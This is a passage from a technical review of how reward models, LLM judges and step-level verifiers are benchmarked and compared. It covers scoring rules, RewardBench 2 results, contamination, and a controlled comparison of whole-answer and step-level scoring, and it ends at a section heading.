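Mukherjee and Sitaram used a balanced subset in their analysis but did not include it in their recipe. Step 6 adds it to guard against a probe that has learned little except length. Their threshold of 0.75 is a rule of thumb from eight benchmarks, none of which falls between 0.62 and 0.77. The gain over order-averaging is also about the same on either side of that gap, so a result near the threshold is a reason to try the probe rather than decide automatically.

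A probe works only on the kind of data it was trained on. When Mukherjee and Sitaram applied one from LLMBar directly to RewardBench 2, its accuracy was 0.29 lower. In a test that left out each of the eight benchmarks in turn, a probe trained on the others beat the judge's verdict on only one. A new type of task therefore needs new human labels. The method also needs the judge's weights, or at least its activations, which providers of closed models do not normally expose. Users of those models can still run the length test, since it requires only the answers and the labels. If the result is high, they should check the judge on length-balanced pairs before they trust its verdicts.

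## What evaluator benchmarks measure and what they predict

Someone choosing an evaluator usually starts from a published table of scores. Each score measures how often an evaluator agreed with labels fixed in advance, on one set of prompts and under one scoring rule. Changing the rule can lower an evaluator's score by ten points even if its judgments stay the same.

### How the tests work

In the simplest test, the evaluator compares two answers to a prompt and is correct if it prefers the one labelled as better. Guessing scores 50%. A harder version has one correct answer among four, so guessing scores 25%. If a scalar model ranks the correct answer above any given wrong one 90% of the time, and the three comparisons were independent, it would pick the correct answer out of four only 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). In practice the comparisons are correlated because they share the same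 correct answer, so the figure is somewhat higher, but 75% on a four-way test can still be a better result than 85% on pairs.

A generative judge's score also depends on how the benchmark handles answer order. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers, each in both orders. It is right both times on 65 pairs, wrong both times on 15, and right in only one order on the other 20. If each order counts separately, the judge scores 75%. If a pair counts only when both verdicts are right, it scores 65%. Under this stricter rule, random guessing scores 25% on average, and a judge that always picks the first answer scores 0%.

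The stricter rule barely affects scalar models, because they score each answer on its own. In *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), swapping the order of the answers changed 0.19% of a scalar reward model's verdicts and 21.88% of a generative judge's.

A benchmark's labels can record which answer people preferred or which answer is correct. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes a benchmark called PPE that has a part for each kind of label. The first contains 16,038 pairs labelled by human preference. The second contains 2,555 prompts with 32 answers each, drawn from tasks such as maths and coding where a program can check the result. A developer should know which kind of label a score is based on, because ranking a persuasive wrong answer above a correct one may match the label in the first part but is always an error in the second.

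Tests of step-level verifiers ask for a location. In ProcessBench it is the first wrong step, if there is one. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) gives the formula for the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of two accuracies:

F1 = 2 × (accuracy on flawed solutions × accuracy on correct solutions) / (sum of the two accuracies)

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on correct solutions and accuracy on flawed ones, so it stays close to the lower of the two. On olympiad problems, Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct passed 97.3% of the correct solutions but found the first error in only 19.5% of the flawed ones. Its F1 score of 32.5 describes a checker that approves nearly everything better than the ordinary average of 58.4 would.

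### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a widely used test of whole-answer evaluators. It contains 1,865 prompts in six domains. About 70% are questions that people had asked chatbots and that had not appeared in earlier tests. Except in the Ties domain, each prompt comes with one correct answer and three wrong ones. The table compares the highest-scoring evaluator of 2025, the scalar model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro acting as a generative judge.

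| Domain | Prompts | Source of the labels | Skywork 8B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Agreement between two language models | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Programs that check a constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" | 66.3 | 61.9 |
| Maths | 183 | Majority vote, then a manual check | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 450 | GPT-4o with rubrics, then a manual check | 96.7 | 88.1 |
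| Focus (staying on topic) | 495 | Wrong answers written to altered prompts | 98.4 | 80.5 |
| Ties | 102 | Manual | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Average | 1,865 | | 84.1 | 79.5 |

The Ties domain covers questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Part of the score depends on ranking every correct answer above every wrong one. The rest depends on whether the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. Suppose a model gives "red" 3.0, "green" 2.8, "blue" 2.5 and the wrong answer "pink" 0.5. The gap is 2.0 and the spread is 0.5, so the model passes both parts. If "blue" received 0.9 instead, the order would still be right, but the gap would shrink to 0.4 and the spread would grow to 2.1. A policy trained on those scores would gain more by switching from "blue" to "red" than from "pink" to "blue".

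The average gives each domain the same weight, so one Ties prompt counts almost five times as much as one Focus prompt. Scores on small domains are also noisy. Skywork's lead of 4.4 points on precise instructions is seven prompts out of 160, too few to show that it is better at them. Gemini's lead in maths, 22 prompts out of 183, is unlikely to be chance, and Skywork's lead on Focus is even larger.

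The scalar models' lead in staying on topic and the generative judges' lead in maths come partly from differences in training data and base models. When Malik and colleagues trained their own scalar models, the preference data published by Skywork's developers particularly helped with focus and safety, the two domains where Skywork scores above 96. Maths scores depended mostly on the base model. Scalar models built on Qwen 2.5 7B did better at maths than ones built on Llama models ten times the size. A fair test of the designs has to hold the base model and the data fixed, as the four-design experiment in the next section does.

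These are 2025 figures, and newer judges have closed most of the gap. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning on 300 RewardBench 2 prompts, excluding Ties, and it scored 88.5. Skywork's 84.1 is not directly comparable because it includes Ties. When published results are pooled by prompt without Ties, Skywork scores 89.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 80.4. Judges have therefore gained about eight points, enough to draw level with an 8-billion-parameter scalar model from 2025.

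Evaluators still perform differently across domains. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) compares a judge that writes its own criteria with a Skywork scalar model. The judge scored higher on precise instructions (81.9 against 64.1) but lower on safety (72.4 against 96.7). Based on these scores, a developer should choose the scalar model to filter harmful outputs and the judge to check formatting rules.

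### Scores in 2026

The table gives each benchmark's highest score from a group of comparisons published in 2026. The ProcessBench and PRMBench comparisons leave out current frontier models, so those scores are lower bounds.

| Benchmark | Task | Score | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | Pick one correct answer out of four; rank tied answers | 85.0 | Skill-RM, using Qwen3.5-27B |
| JudgeBench | Pick the correct answer of two | 94.7 | Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning |
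| RM-Bench | Pick the better answer of two despite differences in style | 96.0 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M |
| ProcessBench | Find the first wrong step | 87.9 | o1-mini |
| PRMBench | Detect nine kinds of fault in reasoning steps | 74.6 | GPRM-14B |
| VerifyBench | Compare an answer with a reference answer | 96.75 | AutoVerifier, using GPT-5.4-Mini |
| VerifyBench-Hard | The same, on cases where strong models disagree | 92.43 | AutoVerifier, using GPT-5.4-Mini |

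*Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports the 85.0 on RewardBench 2. Its system gives an ordinary judge a written procedure and a store of rubrics, checklists and tools to consult. The same judge scored 81.1 without them. Pasting the resources straight into the prompt lowered the score to 77.7, so the procedure matters more than the resources themselves.

**JudgeBench** tests factual and logical correctness on 350 response pairs. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 94.7 in Subramanian's results, which are averaged over both orders of each pair. GPT-5.6 with reasoning scored 93.1, or about six fewer pairs. *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter rule, counting a pair as correct only if the judge was right in both orders, and GPT-5 scored 84.86. The ten-point gap between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5.5 therefore reflects both real progress and the change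 of scoring rule, and the published figures do not show how much each contributed.

Each prompt in RM-Bench has three versions of the better answer and three of the worse one, from plain to elaborate. Combining them gives nine pairs per prompt (*Beyond Rubrics*, 2026). The worse answer is more elaborate in "hard" pairs and plainer in "easy" pairs. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists the easy and hard scores separately, which is more informative than the average. An older Skywork model with 27 billion parameters scored 88.9 on easy pairs and 42.1 on hard ones, so it preferred the worse answer in more than half of the hard pairs. The current leader scored 97.6 and 93.5.

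*GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports ProcessBench and PRMBench scores for a verifier that reads the steps before and after the one it is judging. On ProcessBench, the verifier scored 75.8, well below the 87.9 of OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model from 2024. On PRMBench, it beat o1-mini by 74.6 to 68.8. PRMBench also covers faults such as redundant steps and circular logic, which a search for the first wrong step can miss. One of its nine categories, consistency across different solution methods, hardly separates evaluators. Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct scored 100 on it despite scoring only 57.4 overall.

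**VerifyBench** gives the evaluator a question, a reference answer and a model's answer, and the evaluator decides whether the two answers agree. At least two people labelled each item, according to *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026). The scores in the table are from *AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026), whose system collects a judge's recurring mistakes and uses fixed code to handle some of them. The system raises the score by about two points on the hard set and only slightly on the standard set, where GPT-5.4-Mini with the benchmark's own prompt already scored 96.30.

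Some of the remaining disagreements on such tests may have no right answer. Zhao and colleagues give the example of 1 + 3.14 and 1 + π. These differ in an exact calculation but are equivalent in an applied problem that expects rounding, so an evaluator has to guess which convention the labellers followed.

On VerifyBench, exact text matching scored higher on the hard set (70.76) than on the standard one (50.55). Exact matching rejects nearly every answer, so its accuracy probably reflects the share of wrong answers in each set. An evaluator's accuracy on any yes-or-no test is hard to interpret without knowing what always answering "no" would score.

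### Why scores do not rank the designs

Giving an evaluator a reference answer can raise its score more than switching to a better evaluator. Subramanian tested 14 decision models, which output probabilities for a fixed set of options without writing any text. Without references, the best scored 84.6 on JudgeBench. When GPT-5.6 supplied a short reference answer for each prompt, eleven of the 14 scored between 90.3 and 93.4. On RewardBench 2, references lowered the strongest model's score from 87.0 to 81.8, perhaps because many of the benchmark's prompts have no single final answer to match. A score of 96 on VerifyBench, which supplies reference answers, is therefore weak evidence of how the same model would judge an open-ended question without one.

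Step-level tests also work differently for scalar verifiers, which need a cut-off before their numbers can mark a step as wrong. According to *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), the usual protocol is to use the cut-off that gives the highest F1 on ProcessBench's own MATH subset. The MATH score is therefore slightly inflated, because the cut-off was chosen on the same data. A user with different problems will have to find a new cut-off and may not do as well.

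In several domains, the labels come from other models. For factuality, Malik and colleagues kept an answer only when two language models agreed on whether it was accurate, and spot-checked the results. This removes many doubtful labels, but it also removes cases that are hard for language models to judge. If both labelling models make the same mistake, a judge that also makes it is scored as correct. An evaluator's factuality score therefore partly measures its agreement with other language models.

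Contamination is harder to measure. Malik and colleagues found no overlap between their prompts and twenty common test sets, but RewardBench 2 has been public since 2025 and developers can now tune to it. Leading models on the first RewardBench scored 20 or more points lower on the second. Much of that drop reflects harder questions and the lower score from guessing. However, the two sets of scores agreed less closely for other developers' models than for Malik and colleagues' own, and the team suspects that some developers had optimised for the first benchmark.

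Tuning on a benchmark can make scores less comparable even when it is disclosed and legitimate. *Beyond Rubrics* uses 500 RewardBench 2 prompts to develop its method and tests on the rest, excluding Ties. Skill-RM's store of resources draws partly on benchmark documentation. Neither result is directly comparable with the score of an evaluator whose developers never looked at the benchmark.

Answer length can also reveal the label, which is why the previous section describes a length-only test. RM-Bench is designed to control for length, so its hard pairs are a useful second check. Subramanian found that GPT-5.6 without reasoning lost 11.3 points when the wrong answer was more elaborate, while most of the decision models lost between 15 and 33.

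A paper's choice of competitors can matter as much as the benchmark. *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) claims state-of-the-art results with a generative model that scores 76.1 on RM-Bench, but the general-purpose judges in its table are models from 2024, such as GPT-4o. Xu and colleagues had already reported 93.8 for GPT-5, and the Skill-RM comparison had listed 92.8 for the Skywork scalar model, which has as many parameters as RIGHTDIFF's larger version. The RIGHTDIFF table also gives 70.5 for FARE-Qwen3-8B, whereas Xu and colleagues, who developed FARE, reported 79.2 for their 8-billion-parameter version. If the two are the same model, the test setup accounts for nearly nine points, which is more than RIGHTDIFF's 5.6-point lead over FARE in the table.

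Comparisons between benchmark scores are more reliable when the rows come from a single run. In the Skill-RM paper, Chen and colleagues mark which scores they measured themselves and which they copied. They compare Skill-RM with a plain Qwen3.5-27B judge using the same model, prompts and settings, so the 3.9-point difference on RewardBench 2 is better evidence than any gap between two copied numbers.

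### What a high score predicts

Malik and colleagues tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict success in best-of-N selection. Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model, generated 16 answers to each question from seven test sets covering skills such as maths, coding, factual recall and instruction following. For each question, the researchers selected the answer to which each of 113 reward models gave its highest score, and measured how good the selected answers were. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of its selected answers was 0.87.

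Factuality scores were the best single predictor. Maths scores predicted results on maths and coding tasks particularly well, so a developer with a narrow task can learn more from the score for the relevant domain than from the average. Focus and Ties scores were weaker predictors because none of the seven test sets directly measures those skills.

A correlation of 0.87 accounts for about three-quarters of the variation among models that ranged from poor to excellent. It supports choosing a model that scores 80 over one that scores 60, but only weakly supports choosing 84 over 82. All the answers came from one policy, so the correlation may not hold for a stronger policy, which makes different mistakes.

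How much a better evaluator helps depends on the answers it can choose from. In the Skill-RM experiments, with ten candidate answers to each grade-school maths problem, the plain judge picked a correct one for 97.7% of problems and Skill-RM for 97.8%. A perfect evaluator would have reached 97.9%. Instruction following and one of the two coding sets left more room for improvement, and Skill-RM's advantage was clearer there.

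In reinforcement learning, by contrast, large differences in benchmark score can make little difference to the trained policy. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same Tulu policy with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and averaged the trained policies' scores on nine tasks. Before PPO, the policy averaged 54.1. Very weak reward models gave worse results, but those that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 all produced policies of similar quality. These policies roughly matched one trained directly on the preference data with DPO, which averaged 60.3.

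The plateau is limited evidence because it stops at 68.5, well short of Skywork's 84.1, so the experiment doesn't show whether the best evaluators would do better. Malik and colleagues also reported only the best checkpoint for each policy over a range of training settings. This hides any damage from training too long against a flawed score, which a developer without a reliable outside test might not notice. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) similarly argues, from finance and legal tasks, that post-training tolerates a good deal of error in the reward.

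Ranking accuracy also does not measure how far apart scores are, which matters for training. A reward model that gave every correct answer 0.51 and every wrong answer 0.50 would be perfect on RewardBench 2's four-way questions and in best-of-N selection, but a policy would learn slowly from such small differences. Malik and colleagues cite earlier research which found that training depends on the variation in a reward model's scores as well as their accuracy. In their own experiments, training also depended strongly on whether the reward model and the policy came from the same model family, and some high-scoring reward models failed because they came from a different one. They advise developers to use a leading reward model's training recipe rather than the model itself.

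Even when a model is used only for judging, a high average benchmark score may not carry over to a specific task. The Skill-RM paper reports results on IF-RewardBench, which tests how well evaluators rank answers by instruction compliance. Scores are Kendall correlations, where 1 means the same order as the labels and 0 means no relation. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.133 and the plain Qwen3.5-27B judge scored 0.411, although Skywork's average on RewardBench 2 is three points higher. Skywork's lowest domain score on RewardBench 2 was for precise instructions, a weakness that the average didn't show.

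Verdict accuracy is also a poor measure of the quality of a judge's reasons. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, trained a judge that compares two answers on several criteria before it names a winner. When they rewarded only the final verdict, its accuracy on verdicts rose from 72.75% to 74.93%, while its accuracy on the individual criteria fell from 58.62% to 54.28%. A preference benchmark would have recorded only the improvement. A language model organised the human feedback into reference judgments for the criteria, so the exact figures depend partly on that model. Anyone who plans to show reviewers a judge's reasons should have people check a sample of those reasons as well as the verdicts.

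## Scoring whole answers or single steps: a controlled comparison

To test whether it is better to score whole answers or single steps, Lee and colleagues trained all four designs from the same base models on the same questions and chains of reasoning.

All four evaluators, including the whole-answer designs, receive the full chain. Some papers use "outcome" more narrowly. In *To Mix or To Merge* (2026), an outcome-based judge receives only the final answer, so it has much less information than the whole-answer evaluators in this experiment.

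### How the experiment worked

The maths evaluators had 1.5 or 7 billion parameters and were trained on PRM800K, the human step labels that OpenAI released in 2023. Lee and colleagues tested them on ProcessBench but made the task easier. The evaluator only had to judge whether the final answer was correct, and a score above 0.5 counted as yes. The F1 score in this test combines the share of accepted answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that the evaluator accepts. In a separate best-of-N test, each evaluator picked one of 16 answers to each question.

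For other subjects, the researchers used MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option multiple-choice questions in 14 domains, including law, health, history and engineering. The training set has 5,750 questions and about 84,000 chains, written by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A larger Llama model marked the first bad step in each chain, because human step labels are expensive in specialised subjects. Five models wrote the test answers. The main evaluators had 14 billion parameters, and two 8-billion-parameter base models served as a check.

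The generative designs also needed examples of written checks. QwQ-32B wrote four checks of each chain, and the researchers kept only those that agreed with the labels. Checks for the generative judge had to match only the label on the answer, while those for the generative step-level verifier had to match every step label up to the first error.

In maths, the whole-answer evaluators also benefited from the human step labels, because Lee and colleagues labelled a solution correct only if every step was correct. On MMLU-Pro, they labelled a chain correct if its final choice matched the answer key, even if the reasoning was wrong. The maths results therefore compare two ways of using step labels, while the MMLU-Pro results compare step labels with labels based only on the answer key.

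### Step scoring wins in maths but not elsewhere

In maths, the scalar step-level verifier generally beat the scalar reward model, as Lightman's team found in 2023. With the smallest base model, the scalar reward model did worse than majority voting, which picks the most common final answer and needs no evaluator. Both generative designs were better at picking answers than either scalar one, with the generative judge slightly ahead of the generative step-level verifier.

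The table shows how often each evaluator picked a correct answer from 16 candidates on MMLU-Pro. The last column is the share of questions with at least one correct answer among the 16.

| Model that wrote the answers | Majority vote | Scalar reward model | Scalar step-level verifier | Generative judge | Generative step-level verifier | Perfect evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 48.4 | 61.1 | 60.3 | 65.3 | 59.7 | 83.8 |
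| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.5 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 70.1 | 67.4 | 84.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.5 | 64.9 | 64.9 | 70.0 | 64.3 | 85.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.0 | 61.9 | 61.3 | 64.6 | 62.2 | 73.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 72.0 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 76.0 | 73.8 | 90.2 |
| Average | 59.1 | 65.6 | 65.4 | 69.2 | 65.5 | 83.5 |

The generative judge came first for all five models, by 2 to 5 points. The two scalar designs tied. On answers from the 70-billion-parameter Llama, they barely improved on majority voting, while the generative judge gained 4 points.

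Lee and colleagues describe the generative step-level verifier as uncompetitive, which is a little harsh. With four answers to choose from, it averaged 60.9, behind the scalar reward model at 62.5 and the scalar step-level verifier at 62.1. With 16 answers it caught up, and it beat both scalar designs on answers from Gemma and the larger Llama. But it takes about 60 times as long to run as a scalar design, so similar scores are a weak reason to use it.

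The ranking held with the two 8-billion-parameter base models, and changing the training settings of the step-level designs made little difference. The researchers also tested the evaluators trained on MMLU-Pro on medical and law exams, where both generative designs clearly beat the scalar ones. The generative judge led on answers from SmolLM3 and roughly tied with the generative step-level verifier on answers from Gemma.

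### Chains that recover from an early error

Suppose the answer about Tim's streaming bill had two more steps. Step 5 corrects the bundle's price from 8 dollars to 16, and step 6 gets the right saving, 34 dollars. If step 3 still scores 0.40, the chain's minimum stays at 0.40 even if the later steps score higher, so the scalar verifier rejects a correct answer. The generative step-level verifier stops at step 3 and never checks the correction.

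Both designs learn this behaviour in training, which ends at the first wrong step on the assumption that everything after it is wrong too. But reasoning models often notice a mistake and fix it. In ProcessBench, 15.3% of the cases contain a wrong step but end in the right answer. Lee and colleagues found that both step-level designs did particularly badly on these chains. A larger base model improved the whole-answer evaluators but made the step-level ones worse, perhaps because a more capable verifier applies the training assumption more faithfully.

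The whole-answer evaluators were using the reasoning, not just remembering the answers to familiar questions. When the researchers kept the last step of each chain but replaced the earlier steps with steps from other chains, the evaluators' scores dropped sharply.

That test does not rule out that the whole-answer evaluators overlooked the error instead of following the correction. Every chain in this group has a correct answer, so an evaluator that accepted everything would get a perfect score. An oversight is also hard to dismiss because their training taught them to reject any maths solution with a wrong step, so they should have rejected these chains if they had noticed the error.

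A model can also reach the right answer without correcting a wrong step, because a second mistake cancels out the first or because the error doesn't affect the result. A verifier used to check whether the model's reasoning is sound should flag these solutions, but rejecting them when choosing an answer to give a user means discarding correct answers.

### Errors that accumulate with length

A long chain gives a step-level verifier more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a verifier wrongly marks 2% of good steps as bad, independently at each step. Under the minimum rule, one marked step is enough to reject the chain. The share of flawless chains that the verifier rejects is then

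10 steps: 1 − 0.98^10 = 18%

50 steps: 1 − 0.98^50 = 64%

To reject only 18% of the 50-step chains, the verifier would need an error rate of 0.4% per step. This assumes the errors are independent. If the verifier instead misread 2% of chains from start to finish, it would reject 2% of chains at any length. Real verifiers probably fall between these two cases.

Lowering the cut-off for a bad step reduces these false alarms but lets more real errors through. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) studies this trade-off mathematically for step-level verifiers. Many existing verifiers are already too lenient. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that both scalar and generative verifiers often give high scores to plausible but wrong steps.

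Lee and colleagues prove a more general result about length, using the product rule. Let u(t) be the true probability that step t is correct if all earlier steps are, and let û(t) be the verifier's estimate. The true score of a chain with T steps is the product of the u(t), and the verifier's score is the product of the û(t). Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so the error in the log score is

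Δ = Σ [ log û(t) − log u(t) ], summed over steps 1 to T

Part of each step's error is systematic and part is random. The theorem assumes that:

- a correct final step implies that all earlier steps were correct
- the random part has an average variance of at least σ² per step
- random errors more than k steps apart are uncorrelated, and closer ones cancel only to a limited extent (their covariance is at least −ρ)
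- the noise outweighs the cancelling, so σ² is greater than 2kρ.

The expected squared error of the scalar step-level verifier then grows at least in proportion to length:

E[Δ²] ≥ (σ² − 2kρ) × T

For the generative step-level verifier, which samples its written checks, the researchers add a further variance τ² per step:

E[Δ²] ≥ (σ² + τ² − 2kρ) × T

With σ² = 0.04, k = 1 and ρ = 0.01, the scalar bound is 0.2 for 10 steps and 1.0 for 50. The score itself is then typically off by a factor of at least 1.6 for the 10-step chain and 2.7 for the 50-step chain.

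For a whole-answer evaluator with log error ε, the corresponding result is an upper limit that does not mention T:

E[ε²] ≤ τ_orm² + β_orm²

Here τ_orm² is a cap on the random variance and β_orm² is the average squared systematic error. The theorem assumes that the cap is the same at every length, and the limit is constant only if the systematic error doesn't grow either. A judge could easily make more mistakes on a 50-step argument than on a 5-step one, and the proof doesn't rule that out. The theorems explain how step errors can add up, but evidence that whole-answer evaluators avoid the problem has to come from experiments.

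The theorems also differ slightly from the experiments. They assume no recoveries and use the product, whereas the experiments used the minimum for the scalar verifier. A large error in the log score doesn't necessarily change which answer ranks first, because an error that affects all candidates equally doesn't change their order.

Zheng (2026), in *StrictPRMBench*, measured how much the aggregation rule adds to the length problem by deleting one step from a maths solution, having the verifier score the shortened version, and putting it into a pool of 32 candidates. The product of the step scores favours shorter solutions, so the deletion can move a solution up the ranking. The geometric mean corrects for this by taking the T-th root of the product, where T is the number of steps. In all 14 combinations of verifier and test set, the deletion changed the selected solution more often under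 the product than under the geometric mean, by 9.6 percentage points on average. The minimum and the last step's score were also more stable than the product on average.

That stability did not lead to better answers. On the unedited pools, a Qwen verifier chose a correct solution to 447 of 500 grade-school problems under either rule. On 500 harder problems, it chose 372 correct solutions with the product and 369 with the geometric mean. Changing the rule makes selection less sensitive to how an answer is divided into steps, but it does not correct wrong step scores.

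Lee and colleagues examined length directly on MMLU-Pro by sorting the chains into eight groups, from 1–2 steps to 14–162 steps. As length increased, the F1 scores of both step-level designs fell considerably relative to the whole-answer designs. The researchers also correlated each evaluator's gain over majority voting with average chain length across the 14 subjects. The correlation was −0.608 for the generative step-level verifier, −0.058 for the scalar one, 0.316 for the scalar reward model and 0.399 for the generative judge. With so few subjects, a correlation between about −0.53 and 0.53 could easily be chance, and only the generative step-level verifier's falls outside that range.

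### Training data that lost its long chains

Filtering the training examples by agreement with the labels may also have hurt the generative step-level verifier. A check of a 20-step chain must agree with up to 20 labels, so it is much more likely to be discarded than a check of a 3-step chain. On MMLU-Pro, 51% of the checks for the generative judge survived the filter, compared with 28% of those for the step-level verifier. In engineering, only 13.5% of the step-level verifier's checks survived.

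Lee and colleagues measured how far this changed the mix of chain lengths. They used the Wasserstein distance, the average number of steps by which chains in one set would have to grow or shrink to match the lengths in the other. The distance between the training and test chains was 0.2 steps before filtering. Afterwards it was 0.5 for the generative judge and 3.1 for the step-level verifier. In maths, filtering brought the lengths closer to the test set, which fits the verifier's better results there. Across the 14 subjects, the verifier gained less over majority voting where the distance was greater, with a correlation of −0.625.

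The researchers tried two remedies, and neither improved accuracy much. They first relaxed the filter so that a check no longer had to match the exact location of the first error. The survival rate rose from 28% to 45.5%, close to the judge's, and the distance fell from 3.1 to 2.0 steps. But accuracy in choosing among 16 answers from Llama-3.1-8B rose from 64.3 to 64.8, while the judge scored 70.0. They then replaced about 60% of the step labels with labels from Gemini 2.0 Flash, which also gave 64.8 and slightly increased the distance.

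The verifier's smaller training set therefore explains little of the gap. The length shift could still be a cause, since the relaxed filter removed only about a third of the shift. Subjects with long chains also tended to lose the most training data, so the correlations cannot separate the effect of filtering from that of accumulating errors.

### Advice by situation, and its limits

Lee and colleagues turn their results into recommendations:

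| Situation | Recommended design | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Short chains, clean step labels, little time per answer | Scalar step-level verifier | Step labels add useful detail at low cost |
| Long chains or frequent recoveries | Generative judge, or a scalar reward model if computing time is short | Step errors accumulate, and step scoring misses corrections |
| Mixed or changing subjects | Generative judge | It gave the most consistent gains |
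| Noisy step labels | Either whole-answer design | Step-level designs amplify early errors |
| Strict limits on computing time | Either scalar design | Neither has to write out a check |
| Little training data | Either generative design | Both learn more from each example |

The recommendation for small training sets comes from an experiment in which the researchers trained each evaluator on one subject at a time. The scalar designs lost a lot of accuracy compared with training on all 14 subjects, while the generative ones lost little and sometimes improved. The warning about noisy labels comes from maths, where randomly flipping step labels badly degraded the scalar step-level verifier but harmed the generative one less, so the warning is stronger for scalar designs.

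All the tests have an answer key. Lee and colleagues warned in the first version of the paper that the results may not apply to open-ended writing, and the later version adds no test of it. Success is also judged by the final answer, which suits whole-answer scoring, because a chain that reaches the right option out of ten by luck counts as a success. A developer who cares about sound reasoning would need a different test.

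The evaluators were also small by current standards, with at most 14 billion parameters, and the researchers trained only a small set of added weights. None of the evaluators could run code or use other tools, and none was trained with reinforcement learning. A stronger training method could change the ranking, particularly for the generative step-level verifier, whose training data had the clearest flaws.

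### The case for step scoring

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) tested the training method that Lee and colleagues left out. The verifier writes out its reasoning, labels each step and predicts whether the final answer is correct. It gets a reward of 1 if that prediction is right and 0 otherwise, so training needs no step labels. Training on about 3,200 maths solutions raised a 4-billion-parameter model from 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench's own F1 score for finding the first error. That is above the 32-billion-parameter GenPRM (77.6) and below o1-mini (87.9).

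Training made the model much better at finding errors but only slightly better at choosing answers. Given eight answers to each problem in five maths sets, it picked a correct one 72.8% of the time before training and 73.3% after. Majority voting scored 67.8%, and a perfect evaluator would have scored 78.1%. The selection method used the model's whole-answer predictions as well as its step labels, so the result doesn't test step scoring alone.

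Fan and colleagues also explain when training on outcomes should teach a model to check steps. The outcome must be hard to guess without reasoning, the model must learn to predict it accurately, and the correctness of the steps must largely determine it. The last condition is weaker when there are recoveries, and in tasks where an AI agent uses tools and may fail because of an action it never took. On a benchmark of such tasks, the training raised average accuracy at finding the first error by only 2.5 to 5.4 points. One weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, became better at predicting maths outcomes while its ability to locate errors first rose and then fell. A developer who trains a verifier this way should test how well it locates errors as well as how well it predicts outcomes.

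Step scoring can also work outside maths. In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, Chen, Wang and colleagues trained a 72-billion-parameter scalar step-level verifier on maths and used it to choose among computer programs. It beat majority voting in 11 of 12 combinations of test set and answering model. On LiveCodeBench, a 7-billion-parameter coding model reached 22.6% accuracy with the verifier, compared with 15.6% with majority voting. *SAPO* (2026) directly compares step-level with whole-answer scoring and finds that a step-level verifier often did better, particularly on code.

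*ContextPRM* (2025) reports consistent gains in non-mathematical subjects from a verifier trained to judge whether each step follows coherently from its context, rather than whether it is correct in isolation. If that result holds up, Lee and colleagues' step-level designs may have been weak partly because of what their labels measured. In *LSR-Ben* (2026), by contrast, the best step-level verifier trailed the best general language model by more in logic and science than in maths. But that verifier specialised in maths, so the gap reflects its training as well as its design.

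Better use of outcome labels could make step labels unnecessary. The verifier in *The Weakest Link Tells It All* learns its step scores from final answers. On a set of 500 maths problems, it averaged 55.2% accuracy across three answering models and different numbers of candidate answers, compared with 50.2% for majority voting. With 64 candidates, the gain was 12.6 points for the weakest model and 0.8 for the strongest.

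Checking the reasoning can also help in training. *PRIME* (2026) rewarded a policy only when a verifier accepted both its reasoning and its final answer. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 41.7% accuracy, compared with 37.1% when only the answer counted. The stricter reward probably helps because it doesn't encourage lucky guesses. This result supports reading the reasoning, which a generative judge also does, but it doesn't show that each step needs its own score.

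The strongest argument for step scores is that they let a program act before an answer is finished, or repair part of it. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a judge that compares possible actions at each step of an agent's task. A score for the completed task would come too late to guide those choices. The agent succeeded more often as the judge had more actions to compare.

*A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses step scores to decide where to restart a chain. The answering model keeps everything before the lowest-scoring step and rewrites the rest. To get labels cheaply, the paper uses a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many component networks. The model's routing probabilities give a confidence score for each step, and a separate 7-billion-parameter verifier learns to predict that score from the text.

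Deng and colleagues tested the verifier with five answering models on six benchmarks covering maths, code, general knowledge, instruction following and logic. It came first or tied for first in all 30 combinations, and its average lead over the best rival step-level verifier was 1.4 to 1.7 points. A version that used the routing probabilities directly also beat majority voting, by an average of 3.6 points for one answering model and 3.0 for another. They did not compare restarting a chain with giving a generative judge several complete answers using the same amount of compute. A developer who has enough compute for either method should run that comparison on their own task.

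## How step scores go wrong

Restarting a chain at its lowest-scoring step works only if a low score marks a bad step. Whether it does depends on the labels the verifier learned from, because a score between 0 and 1 can measure two different things about a step.

### Two meanings of a step score

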